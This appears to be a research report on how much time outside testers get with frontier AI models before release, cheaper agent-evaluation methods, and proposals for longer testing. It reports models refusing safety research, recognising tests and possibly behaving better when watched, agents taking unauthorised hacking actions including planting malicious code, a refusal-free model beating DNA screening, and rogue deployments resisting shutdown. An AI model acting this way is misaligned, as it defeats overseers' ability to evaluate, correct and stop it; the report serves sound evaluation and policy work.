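UK AISI used those three days to test whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company. It found no sabotage, but the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI had comparable figures for two earlier models, so it was probably reusing existing tests, which would explain the quick results.

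UK AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research at an extremely low rate. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 runs with no sabotage. That result would still be weak evidence if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time.

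Three days also leave little time for elicitation. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with the standard one. An outside tester who had only the standard scaffold, and no time to build another, would have missed that improvement.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received one early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and another on 26 January. Anthropic's system card doesn't give the date Apollo's access ended, but Chen reports that Apollo indicated it had less time than those dates suggest.

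Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour by the model, but its output often included remarks that it might be in a test. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it treats the situation as real. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it told readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends).

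A few more days would probably have made little difference, because rerunning the same tests would have produced more transcripts in which the model mentioned being tested. Apollo needed time to design better tests. It could do some of that work between releases, but it would still need the new model to find out whether the tests worked.

In UK AISI's tests, by contrast, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI and Apollo used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints, and Apollo gave no figure, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they show that one tester's impression of a model may not hold in another's tests.

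Anthropic disclosed that its own staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. Anthropic considered this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that finding relied partly on the evaluations themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that the model's capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures.

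### SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, so OpenAI had two weeks to act on the findings.

Eight days were enough to get precise results on question-and-answer tests. The newer checkpoint scored 52.0% (±0.3 points) on a 322-question test of practical virology and outperformed every human expert who had taken it.

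SecureBio considered its agentic results less conclusive. One evaluation has nine tasks from a protein design project, and SecureBio ran the model at least 20 times on them. But the model refused most of them so often that few usable runs remained. The model's training still led it to refuse many requests even though OpenAI had turned off the separate filter that blocks biology requests.

Three experts also spent about 22 hours in total questioning the checkpoints. SecureBio did not systematically test whether determined users could get round the safeguards, so it was unsure how well they would hold.

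A different version of the model could have solved the refusal problem, but more days of testing would not have. In June 2026, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the agent tries to get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The ordinary version refused outright, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

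SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI could still strengthen the safeguards before releasing it more widely.

### Access times across companies

The table combines the periods that Chen collected with those in the testers' own reports. A dash means that neither gives a relevant limitation.

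| Model and release date | Tester | Access or testing time | Stated limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days | Many failures looked fixable |
| o1, Dec 2024 | US AISI, UK AISI | Not disclosed | Preliminary and partial |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Simple scaffolds only |
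| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | A week or less | Short notice |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | No exact comparison of scaffolds |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Few sabotage scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Apollo | End date not disclosed | No formal assessment |
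| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Refusals; limited safeguard testing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Not disclosed | Refusals by the ordinary version |

The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had a week with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Some of these figures give the period of access, and others give the time the work took. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 exclude any weekend. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. A difference of a few days between two rows may therefore mean very little.

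Sometimes a tester gets no access before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected American organisations, but UK AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, under similar restrictions.

Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 hacking test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic later paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened its controls. Ticong's account doesn't establish that the incident led Anthropic to withhold the newer model, or suggest that a rushed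 launch was the reason.

### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless. All three articles summarise the Financial Times investigation, so they don't corroborate one another.

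The sources also complained about what the testers left out. OpenAI had promised to check whether further training on specialised data would make its models more dangerous, for example by making them more useful for developing biological weapons. These checks take time because someone has to assemble the data, train the model and bring in experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models.

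Another complaint was that testers often received intermediate checkpoints. Outsource Accelerator quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff calling it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated".

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

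Automation shortens evaluations that use existing tests, but it saves much less time when testers need new experiments, as Apollo did.

Whether a checkpoint is close enough to the released model depends on the model. UK AISI confirmed that its findings on an early version of Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final one. But OpenAI had found large gains in hacking between a near-final version of o1-preview and the final one. Anthropic also found that some checkpoints of its models were better at biology and chemistry and others at hacking, so it took the highest score that any checkpoint achieved. An outside tester with one or two checkpoints cannot do this, and can only rely on the developer's assurance or rerun the tests on the final model.

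### How far the dated record supports the report

The table supports the claim that some testers had only days. METR had about a week or less with both o1-preview and GPT-4.5, but at least 15 days with o3. OpenAI released the first two models before the Financial Times article appeared. Other testers may well have had less time with o3, but no dated document in the table confirms it.

The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to judge. Chen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, which is consistent with a long testing period. But OpenAI didn't say how long each expert had access. Comparing GPT-4's whole testing period with one tester's access to a later model would exaggerate the reduction in testing time.

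Anonymous sources can describe pressure that a company would not mention in its own reports, and eight sources are more persuasive than one. But readers can't tell which tests each person worked on or whether any had a grievance. Dates in a system card are easier to check, but the developer decides whether to publish them. Both kinds of evidence indicate that testing time was sometimes very short, but neither shows how common this was.

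### The pace of releases

The Financial Times's sources attributed the shorter tests to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that delayed a release by four weeks for outside testing could lose more than half of that time in the lead.

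In an interview Mint published in December 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, warned that without hard constraints a company could easily talk itself into shortening its tests to stay in the race. Logan Graham, who ran Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told the same reporter that he had never felt a conflict between commercial pressure and the company's safety promises. Neither is neutral, because Hobbhahn's organisation provides outside tests and Graham worked for a developer. Anthropic did delay the release of its first model until early 2023 for more safety testing, but there were fewer competing products at the time.

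Epoch AI's figures make the incentive plausible but don't show that any company shortened a test because of it. A brief lead on an index may be worth less to a company than loyal customers. Developers can avoid some of the delay by letting outside testers start before training ends, but those testers then work on earlier checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a four-week evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version.

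Frequent releases also increase testers' work. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about four and a half months, and it also examined other developers' models. Repeating existing tests is manageable at that pace, but it leaves less time to build new ones.

### Whether testing time is shrinking

The longest testing periods in Chen's compilation are also the oldest. Outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and experts began probing GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch that May. Much of this testing consisted of people questioning the model, and OpenAI doesn't state how long any one person had access to GPT-4o. Even so, the periods disclosed since September 2024 have mostly been shorter, between three working days and three weeks.

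In that later period, access times have varied without a clear trend. METR's time with OpenAI models grew from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic models went from a week or less to eight days, then to three working days. Access time seems to depend at least as much on the developer and the tester as on the date.

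Chen could include only models whose outside testing time was at least roughly known. Many others had outside tests of undisclosed length, and a few of these could change the findings. Developers have little reason to publish an embarrassingly short testing period, so the published times may be longer than usual.

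## Methods for testing agents with fewer tokens and less time

A tester who has one week with a model, and expects the next model within two months, has good reason to look for methods that use fewer tokens and less time. Researchers have tried running fewer tasks, ending runs early, dropping weak agents from a comparison, and forecasting the results of long runs from short ones. Most of this work is meant for public leaderboards, which rank many agents. A safety tester usually has a single model and wants to know the most it can do, and a method that ranks agents well can still misestimate that maximum.

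### Running fewer tasks

Question-and-answer benchmarks can be shrunk much more than agent benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another group replaced a test of 14,000 questions with 100 of them, with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the survey reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

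Agent benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. On the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, success on one task was also a poor guide to success on another, with the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranging from 0.03 to 0.30. Chance explains some of this low correlation, because most of these agents tried each task only once. A task that distinguishes between agents built on one scaffold may not distinguish between agents built on another. Removing tasks also doesn't reduce the cost of running each one that remains.

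In Ndzomga's method, the tester calculates what share of earlier agents solved each task, keeps the tasks that 30 to 70% of them solved, and runs new agents only on those. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a statistical theory of exams. In this theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.05 at 5%.

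The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. To test whether the rankings hold for new scaffolds, Ndzomga chose the tasks using all scaffolds but one and then ranked the agents built on the one left out. The correlation between rankings on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark averaged 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 101 agents on 23 scaffolds, it was 0.98 with 39 of the 89 tasks. The other benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so most of the evidence that the method works on new scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

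Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. When Ndzomga held out single agents, the best selection method on each benchmark explained an average of 90% of the variation in full scores. For held-out scaffolds, the average fell to 65%. On one web-browsing benchmark, the prediction was worse than guessing the average score for every agent. Ndzomga therefore advises against the method when a tester needs to make absolute claims about capability.

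Safety testers have to make those claims. The filter also removes the tasks that matter most for safety, which are those that nearly every earlier agent failed. These tasks add only noise to a ranking, and when Ndzomga kept the hardest tasks instead, the rank correlation fell to 0.64. But if a new model solves a hacking task that every earlier model failed, that may be the most important result of the evaluation, and a tester using the filter would never have run the task. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in capability, but nobody knows before release whether the new model is such a jump.

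The method can also be used only after about five to ten agents have completed the full benchmark, and stable results require closer to fifteen. It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

A related method skips whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores on many benchmarks from the few the tester has run, using only data from models released earlier. Across 27 models, the typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures count the known scores as errors of zero, so the error falls partly because more scores are known. The predictions depend on how earlier models' scores correlated across benchmarks, and a model trained heavily on one dangerous skill could fail to fit that pattern.

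### Stopping runs early

Whether an agent will succeed is often clear before its run ends. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step software repair in which the agent made its only code change at step 23. The change was correct, and the agent spent the remaining 22 steps checking it. Other agents repeat the same edit and get the same error message until they reach their limit.

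EarlyEval monitors an agent's run and stops it once the outcome looks certain. The researchers trained it on more than 21,000 completed runs with known results. After each step, it calculates several hundred features. Some describe behaviour, such as how many files the agent has read per edit, how long it has gone without an edit, and whether any test has passed. Others summarise the wording of the task, the agent's commands and the replies. Where the benchmark supplies a correct solution, EarlyEval also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it.

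One classifier then uses the features to estimate the probability that the run will succeed, and another estimates the probability that it will fail. If either estimate reaches a threshold, such as 95%, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result. The classifiers are small enough to run in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

Shi and colleagues left out one agent at a time, trained on the rest, and applied the result to the one left out. On TerminalBench, they also ran one test that removed from training every agent with the same model as the left-out agent, and another that removed every agent with the same scaffold.

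| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 90% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 90% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 85% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |

Stopping a run early cuts input tokens by a larger percentage than steps, because the agent rereads the record of the run at each step, and that record is longest at the end. Lower thresholds save more but make the results less accurate. With a threshold of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval saved 63% of steps, with an average error of 4.1 points.

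For a safety tester, the direction of the error matters more than its size, and wrongly stopping runs as failures makes agents look less capable than they are. In the TerminalBench test with new models, EarlyEval stopped about 19% of all runs as failures. About one in ten of those would have succeeded, so about 2% of all runs were lost successes. With only the failure classifier in use, scores fell by 2.0 points on average, but strong agents lost more. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points with the OpenHands scaffold and 3.6 with another. Strong agents have more successes to lose, and they may also recover from positions in which the agents in the training data usually failed.

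The same thing could happen on a larger scale with the hacking tasks that agents in AISI's tests solved only after more than 10 million tokens. A classifier trained on shorter runs could easily classify an agent working on one of these tasks as stuck. A predicted success is also of little use, because a developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to see the attack work.

A tester could estimate how many flagged runs would have succeeded by letting a random sample of them continue. If all 20 runs in a sample fail, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 14% of the flagged runs would have succeeded. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for published scores.

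Early stopping reduces cost more than wall-clock time. On SWE-bench Verified, about two thirds of runs still continued to the end, and if all runs start at the same time, the evaluation takes as long as the longest one.

### Dropping weaker agents

Successive halving is a way to pick one agent from many. The tester spends the same small amount of money running each candidate on tasks, drops the lower-scoring half, divides more money among the rest, and repeats until one is left.

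In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested successive halving on stored results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their target was to choose, in 80% of cases, an agent within a price limit whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit. Successive halving reached this target for $354, or 6.6% of the about $5,400 it had cost to run all 34 agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks.

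The target is lenient, since testing every agent on randomly chosen tasks also reached it, for $756. Much of the saving therefore comes from the target rather than from successive halving. The SciCode data were not enough to distinguish any two agents, and every affordable choice counted as correct. With a quarter of the full budget on SWE-bench, successive halving picked the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its choices scored on average 1.4 points below that agent.

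In the simulation, the tester also knew each task's cost before running it, which is rarely possible with agents. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks instead of six.

Srinivasan and Menzies also examined whether more expensive agents are more accurate. They took the agents that no cheaper agent could match, ordered them by price, and compared each with the next. In 27 of the 35 comparisons across the seven benchmarks, they could not establish from the data that the more expensive agent was better.

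The order of agents on a small benchmark almost inevitably depends partly on luck, so a shorter benchmark that preserves this order also preserves some of the luck. Suppose two equally good agents get different results on m tasks. The chance that the same agent wins all m is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. An agent therefore has to win at least six more tasks than the other to pass the usual 5% test, a gap of 12.5 percentage points on a 48-task benchmark. If each agent wins some of the tasks, the required gap is larger. The top SWE-bench agent cost $171 and beat a $34 agent by 14.6 points, but the gap was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

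A safety tester with one model may have eight scaffolds to try with it. Successive halving, which drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round, suits that choice, but it takes longer than running all the candidates at once. Eight candidates take three rounds, so with 11-hour runs, halving takes at least 33 hours instead of 11. If the tester also shortens the runs in the early rounds, halving may eliminate a scaffold whose advantage appears only in long runs.

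### Choosing a budget by cost per success

The methods so far don't specify how many tokens to give each run. One way to decide is by cost per success, because a low success rate can still be a risk when runs are cheap. In one task from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the agent had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a task that involved moving between machines in a network, 4.16% of runs succeeded, but each success cost $965.

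The measure depends heavily on the limit at which the tester stops a run. In the network task, the average run cost $40.18 but the average successful run cost only $7.15, because a successful agent stops when it reaches the goal and a failing one continues to the limit.

Suppose a tester makes ten runs on each of ten tasks and pays $1 per million tokens. Five runs succeed after 4 million tokens, 15 after 8 million and five after 40 million. The other 75 never succeed.

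| Budget per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | $200 | none |
| 4 million | 5 | $400 | $80 |
| 8 million | 20 | $780 | $39 |
| 20 million | 20 | $1,740 | $87 |
| 40 million | 25 | $3,340 | $134 |

Going from 4 to 8 million tokens costs $380 more and brings 15 more successes, at about $25 each. That is less than the average cost per success so far, so the average falls. Going from 8 to 40 million tokens costs another $2,560 and brings five more successes, at $512 each, so the average rises.

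In this example, the cost per success is lowest at 8 million tokens, and AISI suggests using that lowest point as the budget. But the five late successes might all be on the hardest of the ten tasks. The agent would then fail all ten attempts at that task with a budget of 8 million tokens but succeed in five with 40 million, so a tester using the smaller budget would miss the most dangerous successes.

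Irregular proposes the measure for attackers who have little money, try many targets, can repeat failed attempts without penalty and need only an occasional success. A government attacking one well-guarded system may get only one chance, so its success rate on the first attempt matters more than the price. Irregular also points out that prices fall, so testers should report token counts as well.

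Cost is informative even when every run fails. Irregular contrasts a complex task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. If n runs all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if many runs costing S dollars in total all fail, a rough lower bound on the average cost of a success is S/3. After $10,000, that is about $3,300. This bound applies to that agent at that budget, and a better scaffold could lower it.

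### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a different standard for the budget, a "minimum informative budget", which would be large enough that extra tokens no longer let the model complete new tasks. A low score at that budget would be a sign of low capability rather than of a run that ended too soon.

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solve it, which excludes single lucky successes. A tester could plot the number of such tasks against the budget and look for the point where the number stops rising.

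This definition can miss tasks that an agent solves only occasionally, which is a drawback for safety testing. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. Reach could therefore level off while the agent is still gaining tasks that it solves occasionally, and occasional success is enough for the attacker Irregular describes. To catch these successes, a tester would have to count a task as solved after one verified success, or make many more runs.

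A tester also cannot confirm a minimum budget without exceeding it. Showing that 25 million tokens are enough takes runs of perhaps 50 million. The tester could reuse a budget found with an earlier model, but newer models tend to make better use of long runs, so the old budget may be too small. METR (2026) notes that the common practice of reporting the plateau score has no clear meaning if the score never levels off. It discusses reporting the spending needed to reach a fixed score instead, but that number is finite only if the model can reach the score.

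The right budget also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budget limits to completed runs by security agents. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, success rose unevenly with spending. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work, the agents that spent most did not necessarily do best.

Knowing how long each task takes a person helps testers set token budgets in advance. If 5 million tokens are enough for one-hour tasks, eight-hour tasks would need about 21 to 40 million under AISI's power law. A tester could then give each task its own budget instead of allowing 40 million tokens for every task. AISI found wide variation around the trend, so these budgets would need a generous margin.

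### Forecasting long runs from short ones

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs. It has not yet published a method, but it found a roughly logarithmic relation between budget and success rate on hacking tasks, so one possible method is to measure success rates at small budgets and extrapolate.

The hypothetical model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. A tester makes 400 runs capped at 4 million tokens and finds that 5% have succeeded by 2 million and 10.4% by 4 million. Extending the line gives a forecast of 30% at 50 million, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The same number of tokens would cover only 32 runs at 50 million, with a margin of about 16 points. The forecast is therefore more precise than the direct test if the success rate keeps following the line.

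A tester cannot tell from short runs whether a line fitted to them holds for longer ones. The four agent systems in *When Agents Slow Down* improved at a rising rate at first and at a falling rate later. A line fitted to the early part would be too low, and one fitted near the steepest part would be too high. Thirty-two long runs give a nominally less precise estimate, but each success is something the model actually did.

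#### Rare successes

A tester with perhaps ten runs per task may also want to forecast how often an attacker would succeed within a thousand attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual approach, fitting a straight line to the success rate on logarithmic scales, gave poor forecasts. One reason is that the trend may become straight only when the number of attempts is large, so a line fitted to small numbers has the wrong slope.

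Their own method estimates how difficulty varies across tasks. It assumes that each task has its own success rate p, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The tester finds the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then calculates the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts:

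pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over the fitted distribution. With α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, for example, the average success rate on one attempt is 5%. The formula gives 24% within ten attempts and 49% within 100. If every task had a 5% success rate, the figures would be 40% and 99%.

Kazdan and colleagues also divide the attempts unevenly among tasks. They always give the next attempt to the hardest task, because the results for large k depend almost entirely on tasks with success rates near zero. If several tasks are equally hard, they choose the one with the fewest attempts so far. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem, and the errors were smaller than or similar to those of earlier methods in every setting they tried.

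This method is the opposite of the middle-difficulty filter and suits safety testing much better. But it assumes that attempts are independent, which excludes an attacker who learns from each failure. It also assumes that no task has a success rate of exactly zero, so with enough attempts the formula predicts success on every task, even those the model cannot do at all. The researchers tested it on problems posed as prompts, where 10,000 attempts are affordable. At $10 a run, 10,000 agent runs on one task would cost $100,000, so few testers could check a forecast this way.

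*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task cannot determine the share of tasks an agent would solve within k attempts when k is greater than n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Suppose each task is run once and 5% of runs succeed. The agent may have a 5% chance of success on every task, in which case ten attempts would solve about 40% of tasks. Or it may always solve 5% of the tasks and never the rest, in which case ten attempts would still solve 5%. The data are the same in both cases, so a forecast that uses a beta distribution depends on the assumption that success rates follow that distribution. The paper recommends publishing the full range of values compatible with the data next to any forecast.

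Some forecasts need no access to the new model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict a general rating of model ability, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. In early 2025, they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified and agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from longer runs. Testers could use such a forecast to prepare tasks of the right difficulty before they get access to a new model. They would still need to test the model, because it may not follow the trend.

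### A two-stage plan

The objections above apply to low-compute methods that replace long runs. A tester can instead use a low-compute first pass to decide where long runs are worthwhile. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes an example for static benchmarks called Flash-HELM, which runs low-compute tests on every model and then spends more compute on the top candidates. A safety tester would use the first pass to choose which tasks get long runs, rather than which models.

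The numbers in this plan are illustrative. A tester has one model, 100 hacking tasks and a seven-day window. Tokens cost $1 per million, each agent uses 5 million an hour, and the tester can do 100 runs in parallel.

| Step | Tasks | Runs per task | Tokens per run | Maximum cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs on every task | 100 | 3 | 5 million | $1,500 | 3 hours |
| Long runs on selected tasks | 35 | 10 | 50 million | $17,500 | 40 hours |
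| More long runs on the gravest tasks | 3 | 90 | 50 million | $13,500 | 30 hours |
| Whole plan | 100 | | | $32,500 | 73 hours |
| Long runs on every task, for comparison | 100 | 10 | 50 million | $50,000 | 100 hours |

Suppose the short runs solve 50 of the tasks. Once staff have checked that the successes are genuine, the lower bound on those tasks is settled, and the tasks need no long runs. Of the 50 unsolved tasks, the tester gives long runs to the 30 on which a success would change the release decision, and to five chosen at random from the other 20.

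The tester has to choose those 30 by how dangerous a success would be, not by how close the short runs came. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so in a first pass at 5 million, capable and incapable models would all have failed. Tasks that take a person a day or more should get long runs regardless of the first-pass results.

If all ten long runs fail on each of the three most serious tasks, 90 more runs on each would bring the total to 100 per task. If those also failed, the success rate on each task would be below about 3%. Doing ten long runs on every task would cost $17,500 more and, even if all of them failed, would only put the success rate on each task below 26%.

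The tester uses the five random tasks to check the selection. If long runs solve one of them, several of the 15 untested tasks are probably solvable too, and the tester should extend the second step. If long runs solve none, as many as eight of the 20 could still be solvable at 95% confidence. This weak assurance is acceptable only if the tester was right that those tasks would not affect the decision.

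Methods made for ranking are useful before the window opens, when the aim is to rank scaffolds. A tester can use middle-difficulty tasks, early stopping and successive halving with an older model to find two or three good ones. The best scaffold for one model may not be the best for the next, so a short comparison on the new model's practice tasks can then settle the choice.

In this example, the plan leaves nearly four days for reading transcripts, fixing faults and rerunning tasks, compared with less than three if every task gets long runs. The advantage shrinks as runs get longer. An attempt on the MirrorCode leaderboard can take seven days, so testers with a week's access would have to start such runs on the first morning, before they had results from short runs to guide them.

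## Proposals to change how much time and access testers get

Cheaper methods help testers do more in a short access window but don't change the window. Other proposals would lengthen it, open it earlier in a model's development, or stop tying tests to launches. These proposals differ in whether they relieve a shortage of elapsed time, tokens or staff. Extra time does little for a testing group that has no staff free to use it.

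### Minimum testing periods

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes close to setting a minimum testing period. Its safety chapter calls for developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 working days as an example that suits most serious risks and methods. It also calls for enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough staff and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, the teams should also have access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

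On paper, these provisions address all three shortages. Twenty working days span four weeks, which is enough time for 61 of the 11-hour runs in the earlier illustration, done one after another, compared with 15 in a week. The 19-day MirrorCode run would also fit.

However, the 20 days are only an example, and they apply to evaluation teams in general, so a developer could spend a month on its own tests and still give an outside group only a few days. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, but UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators, but it exempts a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified. Only a few dozen testing organisations exist worldwide, so developers could use that exception often.

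A delay puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its competitors must wait too. A voluntary code can't ensure this, because developers can decline to sign it, as Meta did. The American order of June 2026 doesn't ensure it either, because its thirty days of government access are a maximum, not a minimum.

A developer can still use a model internally during a longer wait before release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves might steal a powerful model before its release.

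A rule that also covered internal use could start the waiting period earlier. For example, it could require the developer to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that checkpoint internally. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The auditor could therefore confirm later which version the developer had registered, and when, without holding a copy of the model.

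The hash would not show whether the developer had kept to the wait, so the auditor would also need reliable records of who used the model. Further training changes the hash, so the rules would have to specify how much change to the model restarts the wait. Outside testers would gain time only if the developer gave them the checkpoint when the wait began.

On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a narrower measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the blog post announcing the measure, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Fourteen days is long enough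 for 30 of the 11-hour runs in sequence, but not for the 19-day run.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said this let the company move more people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A pause in development can therefore ease a developer's shortage of staff as well as time, but outside groups can't reassign the developer's engineers to their own tests.

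### Assessments on a calendar

METR has tried separating its assessments from launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as organisations instead of assessing a single model. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

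Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval to disclose the non-public facts it wanted to include, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against shutdown efforts.

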